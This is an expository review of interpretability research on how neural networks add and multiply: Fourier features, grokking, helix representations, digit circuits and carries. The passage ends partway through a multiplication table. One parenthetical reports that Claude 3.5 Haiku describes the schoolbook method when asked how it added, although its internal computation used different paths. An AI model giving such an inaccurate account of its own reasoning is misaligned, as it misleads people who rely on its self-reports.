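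Each frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, but these wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores separates the right answer from all of them. For a wrong answer 8 places from the right one, frequency 14 gives 0.998 but frequency 35 gives −0.99. If all five of the network's frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, scores 2.59. The gap of 2.4 is more than 1,500 times as large as the gap with one frequency.

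The network converts scores into probabilities with softmax, so the ratio of two probabilities depends on the difference between their scores. To make the right answer 1,000 times as probable as its nearest rival, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 4,500. With the five frequencies, a factor of about 3 is enough. Large factors require large parameters, which weight decay penalizes.

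McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough, a number that grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For $p = 113$, their formula implies that four random frequencies leave a gap of more than 0.4 at least half the time. In experiments with moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies that trained networks used also grew roughly logarithmically. Networks rarely used just one frequency.

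### Clock and pizza

The identities require the network to multiply a value that depends on $a$ by a value that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because a weight computed from one input can multiply information from the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without that ability by comparing an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention always weighted the inputs equally, using $p = 59$. They called the method described above the clock, and found a different one, the pizza, in the network with fixed attention.

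The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network only has to identify the line, or the pair of opposite "pizza slices" around it. This takes an operation like an absolute value, which MLP units can easily supply. The score for each frequency becomes

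$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes some questions harder than others. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the factor is 0.90, but for 5 + 1 it is 0.22, because 5 and 1 are almost opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the two sums are different.

When Zhong and colleagues limited the fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary transformer reached 100% with three circles. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the clock formula accounted for 75%. A network can therefore reach high accuracy on the whole table by combining several parts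 that each fail on a predictable set of inputs.

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there are two methods. They examined groups of MLP units that share a frequency, including units in two networks that Zhong's group had published, one a "clock" and the other a "pizza". In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the same filled disc, the shape that averaging produces. They conclude that the clock form "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof relies on assumptions about the units' wave patterns, and they checked these assumptions in many trained networks.

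McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency favours a set of candidates that includes the right answer, and only the right answer is in all the sets. The dispute is about how a network combines its inputs, which both sides agree it represents as sines and cosines at a few frequencies.

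### Why generalization comes late

The sudden rise in test accuracy hides a gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two measures: the loss when they kept only the five final frequencies in the scores, and the loss on training data when they removed those frequencies. They divided training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
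- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The network comes to rely on the five frequencies for the training pairs, while its loss on other pairs stays high.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The memorised solution disappears, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly drops.

On this account, weight decay drives the change. Memorising more pairs requires larger weights, while the trigonometric method needs no more weight as the number of pairs grows. Nanda and colleagues' network generalized at once when 60% or more of the pairs were in training, and never within 40,000 epochs when only 10% or 20% were. Between those fractions, it generalized after a delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with a successful test of this idea. Their theory that memorising and generalizing circuits compete correctly predicted "ungrokking", in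 which a network that has generalized returns to memorising when trained further on too little data.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. Training loss is typically low unless the weights are small, while test loss is low only when the weights are in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data immediately, but its weights have to shrink before it generalizes. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks.

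Weight decay is not always necessary, however. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or another technique that limits memorization, but Power and colleagues trained a network on division without weight decay, and it still generalized after about a million steps. Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities during training can have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the frequencies come from. They studied a two-layer network with 512 hidden units and $p = 23$. At the start, each unit's random weights are a mixture of waves at all 11 possible frequencies. Let $\alpha$ be the height of one such wave in the unit's incoming weights, $\beta$ its height in the outgoing weights, and $D$ the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. Early in training, these change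 at the rates

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

while $D$ moves towards 0. The taller a wave already is, the faster it grows, and a small mismatch speeds it up further. The frequency with the best combination of height and alignment at the start comes to dominate the unit, which He and colleagues compare to holding a winning lottery ticket.

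To study grokking, the researchers trained the network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. At first, all the frequencies in a unit grew, and the mixture fitted the training pairs and their mirror images (4 + 5 if 5 + 4 was in the training data) but failed on other pairs. Then the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the weaker ones, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly brought test accuracy closer to 100%. The growth equations come from a simplified network trained on every pair, with no test set, so the explanation of grokking is based on these measurements, not on the equations.

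Networks can also learn the algorithm without the delay. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed it for addition and multiplication modulo 113 by either fixing the length of the network's internal vectors or making attention uniform. With either change, training and test accuracy rose together. Fixing the length did not help with rearrangements of five objects, where no network generalized in the time allowed.

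### Multiplication becomes addition

Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but earlier studies found no small set of frequencies in these networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the frequency pattern becomes simple once the numbers are reordered.

The reordering uses powers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 with exponents 0 to 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm, so 3 has logarithm 1 and 5 has logarithm 5. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, modulo 6. For 3 × 5, the logarithms add up to 6, which wraps around to 0, and 3 to the power 0 is 1. This matches the direct calculation, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

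Nguyen trained the same type of network as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out 0. The network answered every test question correctly. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 MLP units responded mainly to one frequency. With the numbers sorted by discrete logarithm, 496 units did, and the network's representation of its inputs had four main frequencies. Nguyen found the same mechanism for ten primes from 59 to 113 and, for 113, in about 80% of training runs with different random starts.

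This is expected, as Power and colleagues had already pointed out, because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Multiplication modulo $p$ without 0 is therefore the same task as addition modulo $p-1$ with the numbers renamed. The apparent disorder came from analysing the network with the numbers in an order it did not use.

When the modulus is not prime, no relabelling can turn the whole multiplication table into addition, because multiplying by some nonzero numbers loses information. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied a network trained to multiply modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by the largest factor each shares with 165. Within each of the larger classes, multiplication behaves like addition, and a few frequencies accounted for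 more than 94% of the variation in how the network represented the numbers.

### Correct on all 12,769 inputs

For $p = 113$, there are 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a computer can check whether a network adds every pair correctly. Nanda and colleagues tested their main network on all 8,939 pairs outside the training data. They report an average loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, where the loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer.

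This average is too low for the network to have made even one mistake. If the network's top answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that question is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. One such question among 8,939 would make the average at least 0.00008, more than 300 times the reported figure. The network also got every training pair right, so its addition modulo 113 is exact.

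A network can learn the right mechanism and still get some answers wrong. Nanda and colleagues also found the trigonometric algorithm in two-layer networks, but these averaged 99.6% accuracy over all 12,769 inputs, or about 50 wrong answers per network.

Checking every input becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, so researchers have looked for ways to turn an explanation of a network into a proof about its accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out a general form for such proofs. A program calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the bound holds for any network of that design. Where the explanation does not cover part of the network, the proof assumes the worst case for that part. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that a shorter proof usually guarantees a lower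 accuracy, but that a better explanation can both shorten the proof and raise the accuracy it guarantees.

By the score formula, the right answer leads by at least 2.4 when five frequencies have equal weight, so the rest of the network cannot change the answer if it shifts every score by less than 1.2. The difficulty is proving this limit without trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses the hardest part, the MLP. It notes that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP produces the values the algorithm needs, and that Zhong and colleagues described the MLP of their simplified network only by listing its output for every input. It explains the MLP as performing numerical integration, which approximates an integral by summing many small contributions.

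He and colleagues proved an exact result for an idealised network. They assumed that every frequency has the same number of units, that the units have equal strength and evenly spread wave positions, and that each unit squares its input. Then, apart from a constant factor, the score of candidate $j$ for the sum $x + y$ is

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[\,j = x+y\,] + \frac{p}{4}\,[\,j = 2x\,] + \frac{p}{4}\,[\,j = 2y\,],$$

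where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer 2 scores 2.5. Candidates 3 and 1, which are twice 5 and twice 4, score 0.75, and all the others score −1. The right answer wins for every pair and every odd prime $p$. Trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, though He and colleagues' network for $p = 23$ stayed 100% accurate when they replaced its usual activation function with squaring after training.

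### Why this does not extend to longer numbers

The score formula works for any prime modulus, but each trained network works for only one. A network for $p = 113$ stores one vector and produces one score for each number from 0 to 112, so it cannot take 113 as an input or give it as an answer. Nanda and colleagues trained new networks to get results for $p = 401$. Length generalization does not arise in this task because every number is a single token.

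Enlarging the circle is impractical for adding long numbers. Ten-digit numbers would need 10 billion separate tokens. With one frequency, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the nearest wrong answer is about $2\pi^2/p^2$, so each additional digit makes it 100 times smaller. Extra frequencies restore the gap, but the number needed grows with the logarithm of $p$, which is proportional to the number of digits, so any fixed set of frequencies eventually becomes too small.

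Modular addition also discards the carry, which makes long sums difficult. In the units column of 147 + 255, 7 + 5 is 12, but addition modulo 10 keeps only the 2. Language models use similar sines and cosines for small numbers, but a network that adds long numbers must also find each carry and pass it to the correct column.

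## How language models add small numbers in a single pass

Many language models read and write a short number as one token. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, has a token for every number from 0 to 999, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has one for every number up to 361. When such a model answers "36 + 59 =" directly, it computes the token for the sum from the two number tokens in one forward pass. This is much like what small networks trained on modular addition do, except that the language model learned to add as a by-product of predicting text.

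Researchers have proposed several explanations of how language models add small numbers in a single pass. They test these explanations mainly with causal interventions, in which they change part of the network's internal activity and measure the effect on the answer. Some interventions remove a component's output, and others replace it with that component's output from a different sum, which is called activation patching.

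### Two paths for 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. The evidence comes from a second network that breaks the model's activity down into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. For 36 + 59, one path handles size: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path handles the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths favour 95. (Asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method.)

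The pair features work like entries in a memorised table of single-digit sums. The network needs an intermediate step of this kind because no unit can recognise "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Each unit adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also be above zero, which makes the unit active for a sum of 4 or 6 as well.

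For 36 + 59, the last digit alone leaves candidates that are 10 apart, such as 85, 95 and 105. If the network picks the candidate nearest to its size estimate, it gets the right answer only when the estimate is off by less than 5, which here means between 90 and 100. An estimate of 92 gives 95, but 89 gives 85 and 101 gives 105. An estimate that is off by more than 5 therefore produces an answer that has the correct last digit but is wrong by a multiple of 10.

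Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is not accurate enough, because 40 + 60 = 100 is as far from 95 as from 105. Rounding to the nearest five always works, because each number is off by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4. If the errors in the estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the answer is wrong about 1.2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, it is wrong about 10% of the time. The method needs no separate carry, because a good estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

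Interventions on the model show that the paths are partly independent. Reversing the features for the final 6 leaves the size path mostly intact and changes the answer to 98. The tens digit stays at 9, but the last digit is now that of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gives 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The nearest-candidate rule is too simple to explain the 98. It would give 88, which is closer to the size path's estimate of 92. Some other signal must help keep the tens digit at 9, possibly the model's features of intermediate precision.

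The same digit-pair feature is also active outside written sums, such as when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changes the predicted year to 1998. A memorised list of sums would not explain why the feature affects citations.

This picture of the model is incomplete because the second network reproduces the model's activity with an average error of about 22%, and the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, without explaining them.

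### Size and remainder as waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a similar division between size and remainder in an older model. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. They also read off the model's top-ranked answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, this answer was often within 10 of the correct one but rarely exact.

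The model's scores for all candidate answers can be split into waves, the Fourier features familiar from modular addition. Long waves (low frequencies) raise the scores of all numbers near the answer, while short waves (high frequencies), mainly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder when divided by the period. For 15 + 93 = 108, one MLP layer favoured all even numbers, and adding the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to pick out 108.

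Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by filtering them out of its attention layers, its MLP layers or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each change.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainder) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing long waves from the MLPs produced answers that were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit, while removing short waves from attention produced answers that were off by less than 6. In this model, the MLPs supply most of the information about size. Attention matters more for the remainder, but the MLPs can partly replace it, since removing short waves from both does far more damage than removing them from either alone.

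Models without the extra training make similar mistakes. When GPT-J was given four solved examples, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. The figure was 73% for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weaker evidence because a missed carry from the units also makes an answer wrong by 10. It is especially weak for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals Zhou and colleagues could not inspect.

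### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether missed carries cause these errors in GPT-J. When the model gave a wrong number for a sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, its answer was 10 too small 45.7% of the time and 10 too large 27.9% of the time. If missed carries were the cause, answers that are 10 too small should be especially common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not. They instead attribute the errors to the last stage, in which the model turns its internal result into scores for possible answers. Those scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. Smaller numbers also generally get higher scores, which favours the lower of the two.

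Their explanation of how the model gets that far is a version of the clock method. They propose that the vector for a number $a$ is close to

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top},$$

where the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. A point that moves around a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, so they call this shape a generalized helix. To add two numbers, the model would combine the turns on each circle.

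On the circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are close together on this circle, but the first circle has already given the last digit as 5, so the second only has to separate 95 from 85 and 105, which are 36 degrees away on either side. It can therefore tolerate an error of up to 18 degrees, or 5 units, the same as in the two-path method.

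Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested how well GPT-J could add using the line alone. They fitted a straight line to its number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. An $R^2$ of 0.997 over the numbers 0 to 99 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 per number. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of two numbers is within 0.5 of the truth only about 18% of the time, but within 5 about 97% of the time. The line is therefore too imprecise to add with, but usually precise enough to choose between candidates 10 apart once the circles have determined the last digit.

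The study tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. To test the helix in GPT-J, the researchers ran the model on one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with the vector for another number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The real vector raised it by up to 8.34 points. A vector rebuilt from the nine values of the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose nine-value summary raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

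In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the final position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, which combines the two helices into one, but they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities behind the clock method. The helix for the sum explains less of the computation in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and that model may combine several methods.

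### Votes from narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues, who described a "bag of heuristics", started from individual units. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They first looked for the attention heads and MLPs that matter, using only problems the model answered correctly. With all other components held at their average activity, these heads and MLPs recovered 96% of the correct answer's score, measured relative to the highest score.

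The MLPs in the later layers do most of the computation. In Llama3-8B, the answer can be read from the model's internal activity only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, and about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these units to at least one simple rule, such as "the first number is even". They counted a match when the problems that activated a unit and the problems that fit the rule overlapped by more than 60%, so a unit can match a rule and still miss many of the problems that fit it.

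A few such rules can single out one number. Suppose one unit gives a point to every number in the nineties, another to every odd number, and a third to every multiple of 5. For 36 + 59, the answer 95 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. If the unit for the nineties doesn't activate, 95 ties with 85 and 105, and the model's answer may again be off by 10.

The interventions partly support this account. Switching off all the units that follow one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 units per layer, chosen for the rules that fit a given problem, brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of random units from the same pool lowered it much less. This was true from the earliest training checkpoint tested, so the rules do not seem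 to have replaced an earlier method.

The account is worse at explaining which problems the model gets wrong. Those problems had more matching units on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected the model to fail when too few rules applied. The units' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong.

### A circuit for each digit

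Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for more structure among the units. Using sums of three-digit numbers without carries, they selected units whose activity depended on the digits in one column and grouped them into separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds. They then copied one circuit's activity from one sum to another. If a model working on 347 + 231 = 578 receives the ones circuit's activity from 261 + 512 = 773, it should answer 573.

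This kind of swap often changed the answer in exactly the intended way. In Llama 3 8B, it did so in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When the model did not output the target answer, that answer's probability still usually rose far more than that of other mixtures of the two results.

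These circuits add the digits in each column but do not carry between columns. Baeumel and colleagues took the activity of the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and inserted it into 347 + 231 = 578. In tests of this kind, the model shifted most toward the answer that ignored the carry (572 here) and much less toward the one that included it (582). They conclude that another part of the network probably handles carries, but they did not locate it.

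The result is also some evidence against the two-path method. A model that combined a last digit of 2 with an estimate of 578 should have moved towards 582, the nearest number ending in 2. A stored tens digit explains 572 better. The test isn't decisive, because the reported averages include other sums for which the nearest number has no carry.

Models that write one digit per token have to produce only the first digit of the answer in their first pass. For 347 + 231, Google's Gemma 2 9B has to produce only the 5. Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds circuit in that pass, a tens circuit that mostly disappears after a few layers, and no units circuit. The model seems to process the tens just long enough to check for a carry, as in the one-column heuristic.

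### One mechanism or several

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the same activity at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each important unit in GPT-J as a mixture of waves with the same periods as the helix. Replacing the real inputs with these modelled ones preserved about 75% of the units' performance. A unit that is active only near the peak of a wave of period 10 responds to certain last digits, and one that follows a wave of period 100 responds to a range of sums. Such units would look like heuristics if examined one at a time.

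The digit circuits contain similar units. In a small sample, Baeumel and colleagues found a unit in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999 and one in the ones circuit that responds to even results. They suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit circuits, although they inspected these units only by eye.

The findings do not all agree. In GPT-2-XL, attention contributes much of the remainder, while in GPT-J it mostly moves information and the MLPs do the calculation. The models and their training differ, so both findings may be right. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, which a few waves cannot describe. Nikankin and colleagues likewise regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. In their account, 1.5% of the units in a layer are enough, whereas the digit circuits in Llama 3 8B include about 60%. That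 difference may come from the selection method, since a unit's activity can vary with a digit without much affecting the answer.

The percentages from these studies don't show which account explains most. The 96% from Nikankin and colleagues measures how well a set of components works without the rest of the model, on problems the model gets right. It would be the same whatever the units inside those components were doing. The 86% for the helix measures how well it represents one number before the addition. The digit swaps are a more demanding test because they check for a specific predicted wrong answer, and they succeed in well under half of the cases in the largest model. None of the studies follows the whole calculation from the two numbers to the sum.

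### Why models represent numbers alike

In *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found waves with the same periods, 2, 5 and 10, in the number vectors of every language model they examined, including models that are not transformers. They also found these waves in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

A network's representation can contain a strong wave that repeats every ten numbers and still lose the last digit. Suppose a network stores a number with $m$ tens and last digit $r$ as the single value $r + Bm$. With $B = 0.01$, the numbers 5, 15 and 25 become 5, 5.01 and 5.02, so numbers with the same last digit stay close together. With $B = 1$, the numbers 5, 14 and 23 all become 5, so the last digit can't be recovered. The waves that repeat every ten numbers are equally strong in both cases, because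 their strength depends only on how the average value changes with the last digit.

Fu and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks of about 300 million parameters. A simple classifier could read the last digit from a transformer's number vectors with about 87% accuracy. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text had a stronger period-10 wave, but the classifier did no better than guessing on its vectors. This weakens any argument that relies on the waves alone. The GPT-2-XL and GPT-J studies are less affected because they also changed the waves or the helix and observed the effect on the answers.

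The representation is usable partly because of the way numbers appear in text. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, the transformer scored 85 for the last digit. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with those from another text, the score fell to 29. When they drew every number at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, it fell to chance, though the waves remained. Different models therefore learn similar number vectors because their training text is similar and uses the same decimal system. Scores for remainders after division by 3 or 7, which decimal notation does not show, stayed close to chance.

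Models trained on addition can also learn to represent numbers by their remainders if the numbers are long enough. When a number takes up several three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and transformers trained on nine-digit addition learned to represent remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the sums fit in a single token, the model doesn't need remainders, and the representation it learned varied with the random starting weights and the training method.

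Better representations also make addition easier to learn. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on addition from random weights, it reached 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it number vectors from a model already trained on text and kept those vectors fixed, it learned much faster and reached 100% in all five runs. The larger GPT-2-XL, trained from random weights, reached 94.44% but didn't develop the short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than one trained on text with random numbers. The two models differed throughout, so their number vectors may not be the only reason.

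### Algorithm or heuristics

Whether these models use an algorithm depends partly on the definition of "algorithm". Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for a sequence of steps that applies to all sums. The helix method in GPT-J has such steps, though one of them is still a hypothesis. By this definition, a model can follow an algorithm and still get a fifth of its answers wrong. Nikankin and colleagues contrast an algorithm with a collection of rules that each cover only some cases.

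A stricter test is whether the addition is exact. The proposed procedure must give the right answer for every input in a stated range, and the network must carry it out accurately enough to get every answer right. Combining a last digit with an estimate of the sum's size meets the first condition if the digit is always right and the estimate is always off by less than 5. The small network for addition modulo 113 meets both conditions, but the three pretrained models do not meet the second. Llama3.1-8B, at 98.0% accuracy, gets about 200 of 10,000 two-digit sums wrong, and GPT-J gets about 1,950 wrong.

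What these models do is therefore better described as heuristics than as an algorithm, although "bag of heuristics" makes the rules sound less organised than they are. Some rules handle the sum's size and others its remainder, or different rules handle different columns, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same rules for sums and for journal dates. To call the method an algorithm in the strict sense, researchers would have to show from the network's weights that the errors stay within the limit for every pair, or test every pair and explain how the network gets them all right. Either result would cover only numbers that fit in one token, and GPT-J's number vectors already change abruptly at 100.

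## Carries and partial products in transformers trained on arithmetic

A transformer that reads one digit per token has to move carries between tokens. Researchers can study this more easily in small transformers trained only on arithmetic than in language models, because they choose every training example and can train the same network many times. Small transformers can learn to add numbers of a fixed length almost perfectly. Multiplication is much harder for them to learn, and researchers disagree about why.

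### Carries that run through 9s

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 transformers, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both, using numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The left-to-right method they derived from these networks marks each column as certain to carry (1), certain not to carry (0) or uncertain (U).

The units column is never uncertain because no carry comes into it. A column's value $X$ combines with the value $Y$ of the columns to its right by the rule

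$$\text{combine}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U \\ X & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For 555 + 448, the values from left to right are U, U and 1. The first two combine to U, and U combines with 1 to give 1, so the answer, 1003, has a fourth digit. For 555 + 443, the last value is 0, so the answer, 998, has only three digits. The result is the same however the columns are grouped, so a network can combine several columns at once, which helps explain how two layers can handle a carry through ten columns. Subtraction works the same way with borrows, except that a column is uncertain when its two digits are equal.

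An earlier one-layer network made 12,621 errors in a million five-digit sums. Of the 16 networks trained only on addition, 13 made fewer than ten errors in a million. One of these, for 13-digit numbers, made a single error. The 14-digit network made 199 errors and the 15-digit network made 10. Subtraction alone was harder to learn, and only two of the seven networks trained on it made fewer than ten errors in a million.

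These networks have about 10 million parameters, far more than addition requires. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that designed a five-parameter transformer for adding ten-digit numbers. The transformer answered all 10,010 test additions correctly. It works out each carry from the answer digits it has already written, so it does not have to look ahead. Because the agent chose the parameters directly, the result shows that a transformer this small can represent addition, but not that training would find such a solution.

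### What the checks on addition cover

Quirke and colleagues tested their explanation with an automated search of all 27 accurate networks that could add. In every network, the search found components for each part of the method, at positions where they could perform that part. In four of these networks, the researchers also swapped internal activity between sums. Swaps that altered only the carry determining an answer digit changed that digit and no other, while control swaps did not have this effect.

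They also tested whether the components they had identified were enough on their own. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the output of each of the others with its average. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. With a harsher replacement, the identified components preserved 62%.

The researchers did not find a component that selects the column that decides a long carry, and in networks for longer numbers they could not clearly trace where the carry comes from. The idealised method settles every carry by the equals sign, but the networks do not settle carries that span several columns until they produce the answer.

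A network that makes no errors in a million sums could still have a true error rate as high as 3.7 per million at the 95% confidence level, or about 37,000 errors across the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. In a ten-digit sum, a carry from the units runs through all nine other columns with probability $0.45 \times 10^{-9}$, so only about one in 2,200 tests of a million random sums each would include such a case.

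In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) measured how easily tests miss such errors. They trained 150 transformers for each of three lengths to judge whether a proposed binary sum was correct. No network made an error on either of two checks. In each check, the networks judged up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, each with the correct sum and every version of it that had one wrong bit.

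On pairs kept out of training, 1 of the 150 networks for 8-bit numbers made errors, as did 10 of the networks for 10-bit numbers and 44 of the networks for 12-bit numbers. The ten faulty 10-bit networks typically made about five errors each on 3.1 million test questions, and no two failed on the same question. A random sample would need 3,010,601 of those questions, nearly the whole test, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error from each of the ten.

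### Column totals in multiplication

Multiplication has larger carries and more digits in each column. Number the digits of the two operands from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units. Each answer digit $d_k$ then follows from

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad d_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $s_k$ is the total of the single-digit products in column $k$, $r_k$ is the carry out of that column, and $r_{-1} = 0$.

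For 12 × 34, the units column contains 2 × 4 = 8, so the digit is 8 and nothing carries. The tens column contains 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column contains 1 × 3 = 3, and adding the carry makes it 4, so the answer is 408.

The running sum $m_k = s_k + r_{k-1}$ determines both the digit and the next carry. The table shows $m_k$ for 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965.

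| Column | Products | Total $s_k$ | Carry in | Running sum $m_k$ | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
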